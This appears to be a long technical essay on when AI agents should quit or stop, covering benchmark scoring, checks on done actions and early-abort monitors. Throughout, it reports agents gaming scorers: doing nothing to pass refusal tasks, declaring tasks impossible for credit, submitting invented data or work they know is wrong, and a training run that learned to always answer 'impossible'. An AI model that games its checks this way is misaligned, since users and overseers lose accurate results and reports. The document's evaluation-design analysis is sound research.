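Developers have started to reward quitting in training as well as allow it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one driver of serious misbehavior by models in the company's internal tests. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If these rewards are too large, an agent can earn more by giving up than by working.

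Some benchmarks already have this flaw. τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, contains customer-service requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The verifier counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes all of them, and so scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the agent that does nothing.

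The do-nothing agent never looks up a ticket or tells the customer why a change is impossible. It scores only because the verifier can't tell inactivity from a justified refusal. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, where the judge model accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

A benchmark can have this problem even if it requires the agent to declare some tasks impossible. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of the 361 tasks in OSWorld are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the requested function. The agent earns full credit on these tasks by declaring them infeasible.

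Let u be the share of impossible tasks, and let s be the share of solvable tasks that an agent completes if it tries them. An agent that always tries and never declares a task impossible scores (1 − u)s. An agent that declares every task impossible scores u. Giving up immediately is therefore the better policy when

s < u/(1 − u).

With u = 0.08, the right side is 0.087, so an agent that solves fewer than 8.7% of the solvable tasks would score higher by always declaring impossibility than by always trying. The table applies the same calculation to the other benchmarks.

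| Benchmark | Impossible tasks | Exit that earns credit | Giving up wins if the agent solves less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 4.4% | Answering "N/A" | 4.6% of solvable tasks |
| τ-bench retail | 6% | Doing nothing | 6.4% |
| OSWorld | 8% | Declaring the task infeasible | 8.7% |
| τ-bench airline | 38% | Doing nothing | 61% |

These thresholds assume that an agent that tries gets every impossible task wrong. A real agent will sometimes refuse correctly, which lowers the threshold. The OSWorld threshold still mattered in practice at first, because the earliest models scored below 10% on that benchmark. Scores have since risen to almost 70%, according to Epoch AI, so declaring every task impossible would now be a very poor policy.

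Under scoring like WebArena's, a strong agent can still raise its expected score by declaring a particular task impossible whenever the chance that the task is impossible exceeds the agent's chance of completing it. A penalty for wrong declarations prevents some false alarms, but it also gives the agent more reason to stay silent when it suspects a real obstacle. If cheating can still raise its score, the agent may cheat instead.

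### Scoring quits properly

The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for solvable and impossible tasks, so that a company choosing an agent can see how it does on each. An agent that scores 50% on τ-bench's airline tasks may have passed every impossible task and 19% of the solvable ones, or none of the impossible tasks and 81% of the solvable ones.

Averaging the two scores would bring the problem back. An agent that declares every task impossible would score 0% on solvable tasks and 100% on impossible ones, for an average of 50%. An agent that always tries would score 0% on impossible tasks, so it could match that average only by completing every solvable task. Multiplying the scores avoids this because both agents would then score zero.

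Separate scores for solvable and impossible tasks can still mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. If most of the impossible tasks concern refunds, for example, an agent could score well by rejecting every refund request. Matched pairs prevent this by giving each impossible task a solvable version that is identical except for the obstacle. ImpossibleBench made each impossible task by altering a solvable one, so Zhong and colleagues could measure how much the quit option lowered scores on solvable tasks. AgentAbstain also uses pairs, and gives credit only if the agent handles both versions correctly.

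Half of the tasks in a set of matched pairs are impossible, which is probably far more than an agent meets in ordinary use. An agent's declaration that a task is impossible is less trustworthy when such tasks are rare, as they are in WebArena. A benchmark should therefore publish both how often agents declare solvable tasks impossible and how often they fail to declare impossible ones, so that users can calculate how far to trust a declaration in their own work.

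Another remedy is to require a reason for giving up and give credit only if the reason identifies the actual obstacle. If an agent that declares every OSWorld task impossible could guess the right reason one time in ten, its score would fall from 8% to 0.8%. An agent would then have to solve fewer than 0.9% of the solvable tasks to score higher by always giving up than by trying. The requirement also denies credit to agents that are right by accident, such as one that blames a slow connection when the application lacks the function.

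Agents can often give a good reason. In Gomez's experiment, a judge model with a list of known defects classified 153 of the 154 fault reports as identifying the checker's actual defect. But agents had the reporting tool only on problems with faulty checkers, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would report a fault in a sound checker.

The scorer must check the agent's reason for quitting against the facts, not just check that the agent gave one. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested a scorer for data-collection tasks that checked the form of a submission. An empty data file with tidy supporting records scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented data scored 0.987, the same as the correct data, but got zero when the researchers compared it with the true records. A scorer that accepted any well-written explanation would reward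 invented obstacles in the same way.

Benchmark makers can check an agent's reason for quitting because they usually know what makes each task impossible. In ordinary use, someone has to investigate, and a specific reason makes that much easier. If Claude reports that one test in the `auth.ts` suite accepts expired logins, the user can open that test and check.

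## Checking the done action before accepting it

When an agent takes the done action, the harness can check the work before ending the episode. It then either accepts the action or sends the agent a reason for rejecting it. For example, if Claude tries to stop after its first turn on `auth.ts`, the harness can run the test suite and send Claude the names of the three failing tests so that it can keep working.

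### The propose-and-check loop

```
rejections = 0
while budget remains:
    action = policy(history)
    if action is not DONE:
        result = execute(action)
        add action and result to history
        continue
    verdict, reason = check(task, environment, action)
    if verdict is ACCEPT:
        end episode as "accepted"
    rejections = rejections + 1
    if rejections == cap:
        end episode as "not verified", with reason
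    add action and reason to history
end episode as "out of budget"
```

Without the cap on rejections, a checker that wrongly rejects finished work would keep the agent working until the budget ran out. Systems differ in what happens at the cap. In *NavHarness* (2026), a navigation system for robots, the check can veto only one stop request per task. The harness accepts the next request, and it also lets the robot stop if the check is inconclusive. In *VReAct* (2026), a general design for LLM agents, an agent that reaches the cap ends with a form of quit action, an abstention that names the failed check. Accepting the stop makes sense if the checker is often wrong, and abstaining makes sense if a false success would do serious harm.

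An unreliable checker also needs a low limit on submissions, because the agent can resubmit wrong work until it passes. Suppose a checker catches wrong work 60% of the time and judges each submission independently. An agent that submits the same wrong work up to three times will get it accepted 78% of the time.

Some commercial agents already support the loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach a script called a Stop hook, which runs when the agent tries to stop and can prevent it from stopping. The script can also end the run by setting `continue` to false, which overrides any block, so developers can use it to enforce a cap.

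*HarnessVLN* (Chen, Che et al., 2026) applies the idea to robots that follow directions or search for objects in simulated buildings. The model can't issue the simulator's stop action itself. It calls the `request_stop` tool, and the harness accepts the request only if the target is the right one, the robot is close enough to it and the task's steps are complete. The same model judges whether the target is right, but the harness measures the distance with a depth camera. It requires a reading of at most 2.5 meters or, without a reliable reading, a distance of at most 1 meter to the target's estimated position on its map.

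In one episode, the robot was looking for a picture and asked to stop at step 216. The map put the target 0.40 meters away, but the depth camera measured 4.65 meters, so the harness rejected the request. The robot kept searching, passed the check at step 429 and succeeded, 0.13 meters from the goal. In another search for a picture, the camera measured 1.20 meters at step 46 and the harness accepted the request. The episode failed because the robot was 2.15 meters from the goal along the walkable route, and the benchmark allows only 1 meter. The robot still had more than 450 steps left. A stricter distance limit might have prevented this error, but it could also have rejected some good stops.

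Adding the stop check raised success from 56% to 58% on 100 episodes of following directions, and from 53% to 55% on 100 object searches. A gain of two episodes in each set could easily be due to chance. The gap between success and oracle success hardly changed, from 20 to 19 points in the first set and from 18 to 19 in the second. A check on done actions can't prevent missed stops, because it runs only when the agent proposes to stop.

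### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is a second prompt to the model that did the work. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) tested this on 62 WebArena tasks with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and a limit of 30 steps. When the agent gave its final answer, the harness prompted it to pause, check the web page and think again. The agent could then confirm the answer, revise it or go on working.

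On a second look, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time. In one case, it had stopped because the address book displayed the right address. It then noticed that the task was to change the address, and it clicked the edit button. In another case, it kept its answer of a 30-minute drive because that seemed plausible in normal traffic, a reason that added no evidence.

The table compares one second look with two ways of spending more computation before each action. The figures are averages over three runs.

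| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Longer reasoning before each action | 24.8% |
| Vote among several candidate actions | 25.0% |
| Second look after the done action | 26.1% |
| Second look and longer reasoning | 26.3% |
| Second look and vote | 27.4% |

Further checks raised the success rate to at least 28%. Shen and colleagues argue that acting for longer works better than thinking for longer because only acting gives the agent new information.

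Checking the done action once before accepting it adds only between one and two successes out of 62 tasks. If every run reached a done action, the agent changed its decision on about 15 tasks, so most changes did not turn a failure into a success. Success rose in most of WebArena's domains but fell on the map tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and they found that too many checks lowered performance.

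They therefore tried to train the agent to use extra steps well. Their method trains the model to imitate only the agent's successful attempts at tasks. When training attempts were limited to five steps, only quick successes were kept. The agent learned fast, then got worse, and it often stopped too early in evaluation, where it had 30 steps. With a limit of 20, it at first learned to associate success with exploratory moves such as going back or trying random links, and it improved slowly.

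Shen and colleagues' solution, TTI, raises the step limit during training. The limit is 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from the third on. On the 62 tasks, this schedule reached 32.3%, compared with 29.5% when the limit rose by only one step per round. They then trained on thousands of synthetic tasks and tested on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

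| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit fixed at 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit fixed at 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

A second check still helped the agents trained with TTI, but it helped less as training went on, since the agents had begun to re-check their work unprompted. They did not always act on what they found. One agent, which had to find a code repository from 2022, chose one from 2021, wrote that it "doesn't meet the criteria", and submitted it anyway.

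Recent coding agents rarely need to be told to check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that they tried to verify a complete solution 99.5% of the time. Many wrong solutions passed these checks, and when a check correctly exposed an error, the agent fixed it only 49% of the time.

A harness can also tell the agent that it has rejected the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models on subsets of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Asking the agent to inspect its changes raised average accuracy by less than one point on either benchmark. Three versions of an outright rejection raised it by 2 to 6 points, but increased the cost of a run by about half or more. Agents typically took 12 to 19 more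 steps after a rejection phrased as a message from the user, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect.

Those steps can fix the work or break it. One MiniMax agent had written a search pattern for log files that missed any date placed before the network address. After its done action was rejected, it found the error and passed. A Kimi agent that had to set up a website deployment published test pages when asked to recheck its work. It left them in place and failed, while the same model passed without the check.

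### Requiring evidence

A second prompt accepts the model's word that the work is complete. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes that the agent should instead submit a certificate, which an ordinary program compares with two records that the agent can't edit:

- The contract lists the answers the task requires, which objects and dates they must concern, how many pieces of evidence each one needs, and which calculations the agent may use.
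- The ledger contains a receipt for each tool call, with the value returned, what it refers to, and whether the call succeeded.

The certificate lists a value for every required answer, along with the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it. It also includes digests, short fingerprints computed from the task description and the ledger, which won't match if the certificate was made for another task or the ledger was altered.

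Suppose a user asks how much sales at Store 12 changed from June to July. The contract requires one answer, the July figure minus the June figure, with both figures from Store 12. The agent's tool calls have produced three receipts.

| Receipt | Store | Month | Sales | Call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 12 | June | $41,200 | Yes |
| r2 | 12 | July | $44,900 | Yes |
| r3 | 21 | July | $47,300 | Yes |

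The agent submits a change of $3,700, citing receipts r1 and r2. The program confirms that the digests match, the required answer is present, both receipts exist, succeeded and cover the right store and months, and the contract allows subtraction. It then repeats the calculation, gets $3,700 and accepts the submission.

If the agent had mixed up the store numbers, it would have cited r1 and r3 and reported $6,100. The subtraction would be right, and a reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it. The program would reject the certificate because r3 belongs to another store. It would also reject an answer of $3,900 that cites r1 and r2, because the calculation doesn't give that value, and any answer that cites r4, because no such receipt exists. The agent gets the reason for the rejection and can try again.

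Liu first tested the method on 36 synthetic tasks and made eight faulty versions of each, with faults such as a missing answer or a receipt for the wrong date. The program accepted none of the 288 faulty cases. A language model that read the full record, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 56 of them and rejected 18 of the 36 correct cases. It is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. Liu designed the faults around the rules that the program enforces, which makes the program's perfect score less impressive.

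A second experiment ran the whole loop. Agents started 66 runs with the work incomplete and 66 with sufficient evidence already available. The table compares the certificate with an existing stopping controller and a language model that read the full record.

| Check | Unsupported stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Sufficient work sent back (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
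| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate eliminated 40 bad stops but added only five supported completions. If all the runs that started with sufficient evidence ended well under both methods, agents completed 31 of the other 66 runs with the certificate and 26 with the controller. The remaining 35 certificate runs ended without a supported answer, which is better than a false success. The agents had only four decisions and three extra tool calls, so higher limits might have led to more repairs.

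According to Liu, a certificate proves only that the answer follows from the recorded observations under the contract. The certified answer is still wrong if the sales database is wrong, the contract omits a requirement, or the software that writes the receipts records them incorrectly. The program can repeat only a fixed set of calculations, such as sums, differences and rankings, so it can't certify that a report is well argued or that a website is pleasant to use.

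### Using another judge

When no fixed calculation can check the work, the harness can have a separate agent decide whether to accept the done action. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents for building whole applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the program one feature at a time. An evaluator then operates the running application in a browser, as a user would, and grades it.

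Before the generator writes code for a feature, the two agents negotiate what "done" will mean. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. In a video game maker, the contract for the level editor had 27 criteria, one of which was that the user could fill a rectangle by dragging the mouse. According to Anthropic's post, the evaluator failed this criterion because the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. Work that fell below the minimum score on any grading criterion was sent back.

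Anthropic reports that a single agent built a game maker in 20 minutes for $9, while the full harness took six hours and $200. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input, whereas the harness produced a playable game, though the player could get stuck behind a wall. These are single runs, and they don't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had also expanded the project to 16 features.

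At first, the evaluator found real problems but then judged them minor and approved the work. Its testing was also superficial. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, found judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He had to repeat this several times before the grading was reasonable. He thinks it is much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

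With the later model Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the feature-by-feature contracts and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. In a music program that cost $124 to build, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button didn't record. He found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could already do reliably.

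Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made the controlled comparison that is missing from Anthropic's runs. They gave a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, access to the agent's workspace and allowed it to run its own tests but not to change the work. The agent then used the critic's findings to revise the work. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, and the total cost relative to a run without the check.

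| Check | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model rechecks, with time kept for repairs | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Harness rejects the work (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The best critic clearly beat the best rejection on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench their gains were about equal, but the critic was cheaper, partly because Qwen3.7-Plus costs much less per token than most of the coding models it reviewed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose about 30 tasks from each benchmark, partly to leave room for improvement, so the gains on the full benchmarks may be smaller.

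The critic's tests seem to matter more than its opinion. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python and found no differences in its own comparisons. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, which broke the record format. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed. This critic could run the program, whereas Advani's judges, which mostly missed false successes, could only read about the work.

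More reviewing helped a little. With one version of the critic, accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% after a single review to 66.1% after four successive rounds, or 65.8% with four independent critics. The four critics cost 19% less than the four rounds because the agent revised its work only once, using all their comments. Reviews also take time. One critic correctly found that a program failed to clean up after a cancelled task, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed the program.

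### Wrong rejections

A check can reject correct work, and accuracy gains don't measure how often this happens. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured it on the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench. After each episode, the agent's own model read up to eight of the last messages, cut to 300 characters each, and decided whether the task was complete. It couldn't see the database. In retail, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small airline test, it also rejected 61% of the wrong results, but it rejected 7 of 17 correct ones (41%).

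| Check | Added cost | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model reads the last messages (Zhang, Xu and Chen) | Under $0.01 per episode | 17% in retail, 41% in airline |
| Harness rejects the work (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) | 48–76% | Not reported |
| Certificate (Liu) | $0.0025 per run, plus writing the contract | 0 of 66 |
| Separate critic that runs tests (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) | 0–25% | Not reported |
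| Planner and evaluator (Anthropic) | $191 on one build | Not reported |

Whether a cheap check is worthwhile depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Zhang, Xu and Chen assign a loss L to each wrong result that the harness accepts, but their formula still counts a correct result as a success when the check withholds it. Suppose withholding one costs W. Over the 229 retail episodes, the check stops 83 wrong results, withholds 16 correct ones and costs about $1.81 to run, so it pays if

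83L > 16W + 1.81, that is, L > 0.19W + 0.02.

If a withheld refund confirmation costs the company $5 in staff time, the check is worth running when a false confirmation costs at least about $1. With the airline error rates, that threshold would be about $1.40 plus the small cost of running the check.

These rejections came after the episode, when the agent could no longer repair anything and any mistaken refund had already gone out. In a propose-and-check loop, a wrong rejection does more harm if the agent then breaks something than if it looks again and resubmits the same work. Suppose the checker has the retail error rates and the agent repairs 49% of the errors the checker reports. If 60% of the agent's done actions are correct, the loop repairs about 12% of all episodes and wrongly sends back about 10%, so it helps even if the agent ruins everything sent back by mistake. The same check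 can harm a stronger agent. If 90% of its done actions are correct, the loop repairs only 3% of episodes and wrongly sends back 15%, so it lowers the success rate if the agent ruins more than a fifth of the correct work sent back.

Programs can also reject correct work, and they do so consistently. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs written by language models to verify agents' work. On one retail task, the program by GPT-5.6-sol required a tool's result to be in a structured format, but the tool returned a bare user ID, so the program rejected all nine correct cases before checking any orders. Resubmitting would never have helped, so a harness with this checker would need a cap on resubmissions and a person to read the reason for the rejection.

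### When the checker shares the mistake

A check adds little if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the work. *DeployBench* (2026) asked agents to install and run the software behind research papers. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 32 of their failed runs themselves, and in all 32 they had run a meaningful check first. But they had tested the wrong target, used a weaker test than the benchmark's, or missed a requirement specific to the task. The same checks would have passed again if the agents had rerun them.

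Measurements don't help either if the agent chooses what to measure. In one HarnessVLN episode, the robot had to go down the stairs and enter the room on the left. It selected the wrong place as its target, and the harness confirmed that the robot was within a meter of that place. The robot stopped 6.48 meters from the goal.

A certificate protects against this kind of error only where the contract is specific. In the sales example, the contract named Store 12, so the program could catch an agent that looked up Store 21. If whoever wrote the contract had typed 21, the program would have rejected the right answer and accepted the wrong one. *VReAct* points out that a programmed check passes any error that its rule doesn't cover.

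Separate judges are more likely to notice a misunderstanding, but they aren't fully independent. Anthropic's generator and evaluator both run on Claude and agree on the criteria, so they can overlook the same requirement. The results of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't clearly show that a critic does better if it never sees the agent's reasoning or if it comes from a different model family. Critics that read the agent's full record did better on Terminal-Bench than critics that saw only its changes, did no better on SWE-bench, and did worse on a set of visual tasks that people judged. The Qwen critic raised the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Max, a model from its own family, by 11 to 19 points on Terminal-Bench, more than the average gain across all seven models, but by less than 5 points on SWE-bench.

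The critic's main advantage may be that it reads the task description and writes new tests. If the `auth.ts` suite has no test for expired logins, a harness that reruns the suite will pass a repair that accepts them. A critic that reads the requirement to reject expired logins can write that test.

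## Ending runs that are likely to fail

A check on done actions can't end a run if the agent never proposes to stop. Suppose Claude has spent 40 turns editing the wrong function in `auth.ts` and has ten turns left. The bug is fixable, so declaring the task impossible would be false infeasibility. But this run will probably fail, and the last ten turns will probably cost money without fixing the bug. The decision to end the run should depend on its chance of succeeding within its budget, whether or not the task is solvable.

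Failed runs often use more resources than successful ones. In *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a laptop against the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and it fixed 94 of them. The average failed run used roughly 3% of a large laptop battery, about twice as much energy as the average successful run.

### What a false abort costs

A false abort ends a run that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when stopping runs early is worth this loss. Let g be the share of total spending that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor ends by mistake. The new cost per success, divided by the old one, is

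(1 − g + m) / (1 − r),

so early stopping makes each success cheaper when g > m + r.

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. A monitor that costs $3 in total saves $20 by ending runs early, but three of those runs would have succeeded. Total spending falls to $83 and successes to 57, so each success costs $1.46. The monitor would break even on cost per success if it ended about ten runs that would have succeeded, or 17% of the 60 (r = 17%).

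This break-even calculation counts each lost success as worth the average cost of a success. In the example, the monitor saves $17 and loses three successes, or $5.67 saved per lost success. If a finished task is worth more than $5.67 to its owner, the monitor loses more value than it saves, even though the cost per success has fallen.

Monitoring can cost more than it saves. When Claude Opus 5 judged coding runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures better than any other monitor Liang and colleagues tested. It avoided 16% of spending, but its checks cost 45% of the original total, so cost per success rose by 35%.

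### Asking the agent at every turn

The agent's own model can serve as the monitor. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them. At each turn, they gave the same model the history so far and asked it either to estimate a range for the budget it still needed or to answer "impossible". They then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible".

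The tests covered the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require web-style searches (Search-R1), SWE-bench, and a simulated supply chain called Warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. Stopping saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2, which had a false-abort rate of 6.6%, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a rate of 2.2%.

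GPT-5.2 looks like the more aggressive model, but most of the difference comes from Warehouse.

| Environment | GPT-5.2: tokens saved | GPT-5.2: false alarms | Opus 4.7: tokens saved | Opus 4.7: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% | 0 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Sokoban | 30.5% | 7 | 10.8% | 0 |
| SWE-bench | 19.5% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 90.9% | 176 | 41.9% | 50 |
| All four | 64.1% | 183 | 28.2% | 50 |

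On SWE-bench, Opus saved more than GPT-5.2, and none of the five models raised a false alarm. Warehouse is the least natural of the four tests because it has no built-in criterion for passing or failing. Lin and colleagues gave each recorded run a cash target and resource limits, set so that half of the runs would miss them.

The false-abort rates probably understate the risk of ending a run that would have succeeded. They are calculated per prediction, but a single false alarm is enough to end a run. The published totals also seem to include predictions from failed runs, which can't be false alarms. In Warehouse, 64 of the 128 runs met their targets, and each produced at most 11 predictions, or about 700 in all. GPT-5.2's published rate of 13.8% is its 176 false alarms divided by 1,279 predictions. Dividing by 700 instead gives 25%.

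The savings are too high because Lin and colleagues left out the tokens that the model spends on its estimates. In a live system, those tokens would be the monitoring cost m.

All five models were too optimistic. In each of the 20 combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining budget more often than it overestimated it. On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

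Training can correct some of this. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on recorded outcomes raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether a Sokoban run could finish. Half of the test runs could finish. Without fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning taught the model to always answer "impossible", which earned a small reward whenever it was true.

### Exits inside and outside the agent

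*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding et al., 2025) compares two ways for a model to end a run early. For the intrinsic exit, the agent's prompt tells it to output `EXIT` when the task is complete or further progress is unlikely. For the extrinsic exit, the same model is prompted separately after each step to judge whether the run should end, for example because the agent is repeating itself. Neither exit distinguishes finished work from hopeless work, so each combines a done action with a quit action.

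Lu and colleagues divide each task into subgoals and measure two things:

- Redundancy steps are the steps an unsuccessful agent takes after reaching its last new subgoal. A successful run has none, and in a run that reaches no subgoal every step is redundant.
- Progress degradation is max(PR_ref − PR_exit, 0), where PR_ref and PR_exit are the shares of subgoals reached without and with the exit.

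An agent that reaches the third of four subgoals at step 10 and then fails at step 40 has 30 redundant steps. If an exit ends the run at step 8, when the agent has reached only two subgoals, progress degradation is 25 points.

The table shows results for three models on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with a limit of 40 steps.

| Model | Exit | Success | Redundant steps | Progress lost (points) |
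|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 23.1% | 13.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intrinsic | 14.2% | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extrinsic | 20.9% | 2.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 76.1% | 2.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Intrinsic | 61.2% | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Extrinsic | 70.2% | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 58.2% | 5.0 | – |
| Mistral 24B | Intrinsic | 31.3% | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 24B | Extrinsic | 57.5% | 4.5 | 10.8 |

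Lu and colleagues describe the losses in performance as minor, which is fair for Mistral with the extrinsic exit but not with the intrinsic exit. The extrinsic exit shortened Mistral's average run from 25.9 steps to 20.5 with almost no drop in its success rate. The intrinsic exit nearly halved the success rate and saved only one redundant step per run.

The extrinsic exit can also greatly reduce success. In the BabyAI grid world, it cut Llama 8B's redundant steps from 8.2 to 1.6, but its success rate fell from 41% to 16%. An agent that quits at once takes hardly any redundant steps, so counting them means little without the success rate.

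Progress degradation is also flawed, because it counts losses and ignores gains. Some tasks will go worse on a second attempt by chance, and these losses add to the metric. When Llama 70B could end a run only if both exits agreed, its average progress on ALFWorld rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, but its progress degradation was still 5.8 points.

A false abort does less damage if another agent takes over. In one experiment, Llama 70B continued the ALFWorld runs that Mistral had left unfinished, using what remained of the 40 steps. It finished about 15 tasks, including seven that Mistral had failed when given all 40 steps. Only two tasks that Mistral would have completed went unfinished. Llama solved 76% of the tasks on its own, so handing runs over to it makes sense mainly when it is too expensive to use from the start.

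### Predictors that watch the run

A small separate program can predict failure with much less computation than another call to the model. Pham and colleagues built AgentStop, which uses signals that the agent already produces. At each step, it records the ten lowest probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, the length of the output, and how much of the output repeats the previous step. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty, and repetition suggests a loop. At one chosen step, a set of decision trees trained on earlier runs uses these numbers to estimate the run's chance of success.

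The predictions are only moderately good at telling failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the early steps (guessing gives 0.5). Even so, AgentStop cut the energy wasted on hard web questions and coding tasks by 15–20% while losing less than 5% of the successes. Pham and colleagues count the energy used by a wrongly stopped run as waste, so a program that stops too many runs can increase total waste. With a much smaller agent model, Qwen3-1.7B, AgentStop did no better than guessing, because the token probabilities were similar in successful and failed runs.

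AgentStop may partly be detecting how long a run has lasted. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) compared several predictors on coding runs, with a target of stopping about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AgentStop saved 12.5% of tokens, and a rule based only on duration saved 11.4%. The paper's own predictor, which reads the text of the run, saved 20.4%. The paper also tested restarting the stopped runs, with the target loosened to 10%. This raised the share of bugs fixed by 3 to 4 percentage points on three models, but used 21% to 37% more tokens in total than letting the original runs finish.

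*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts outcomes to make benchmarks cheaper to run. It has one classifier for success and another for failure. Both use counts of edits, tests, errors and repeated actions, along with the text of the task, the agent's actions and the environment's replies. Where the benchmark supplies a reference solution, they also use the overlap between that solution and the agent's work. When either classifier is confident enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result as the score.

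Across three benchmarks, EarlyEval cut 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were right. Agents' measured success rates shifted by one to two points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval ended 35% of runs early and almost exactly preserved the ranking of 16 agents. Removing the reference solution lowered the share of correct predictions only slightly, from 95.0% to 93.9%.

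These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentStop's AUROC, because EarlyEval makes predictions only when its confidence is high. Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on agents that weren't in its training data, but that data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks. This advantage would disappear in ordinary use, where a user's task is usually new.

### A benchmark score and a user's task

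Errors from ending runs early can partly cancel out in a benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval's success classifier ended 20.4% of runs and was wrong on 6.1% of those, while its failure classifier ended 14.4% and was wrong on 3.3% of those. About 1.2% of all runs were therefore counted as successes when they would have failed, and 0.5% were counted as failures when they would have succeeded. Together, these errors raised the average score by about 0.8 points, which an evaluator may accept in return for a quarter fewer steps.

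For a user, the errors don't cancel, because someone whose bug goes unfixed gains nothing when another agent is wrongly credited with success. Even a correct prediction of success can be useless, because the user needs the finished repair and the agent may not have written it yet.

Even a very low false-abort rate can be too high. Liang and colleagues trained a monitor that reads the last three steps of a run, first at step 5 and then every three steps. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it kept 99% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per success by 4.5%. Without it, all 425 runs would have cost $28.44 in total. The published figures imply that it saved about $1.55 after its own costs and lost three successes, or about 52 cents per lost repair. Using the monitor here therefore makes sense only if a working repair is worth less than that to the developer.

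On SWE-bench Pro, where runs are longer, the same monitor ended 70 of 213 runs, 40 of which would have succeeded. The cost per success still fell by 24%. This tradeoff is good for someone who wants to solve as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget and doesn't care which ones, but bad for anyone who needed one of those 40 bugs fixed.

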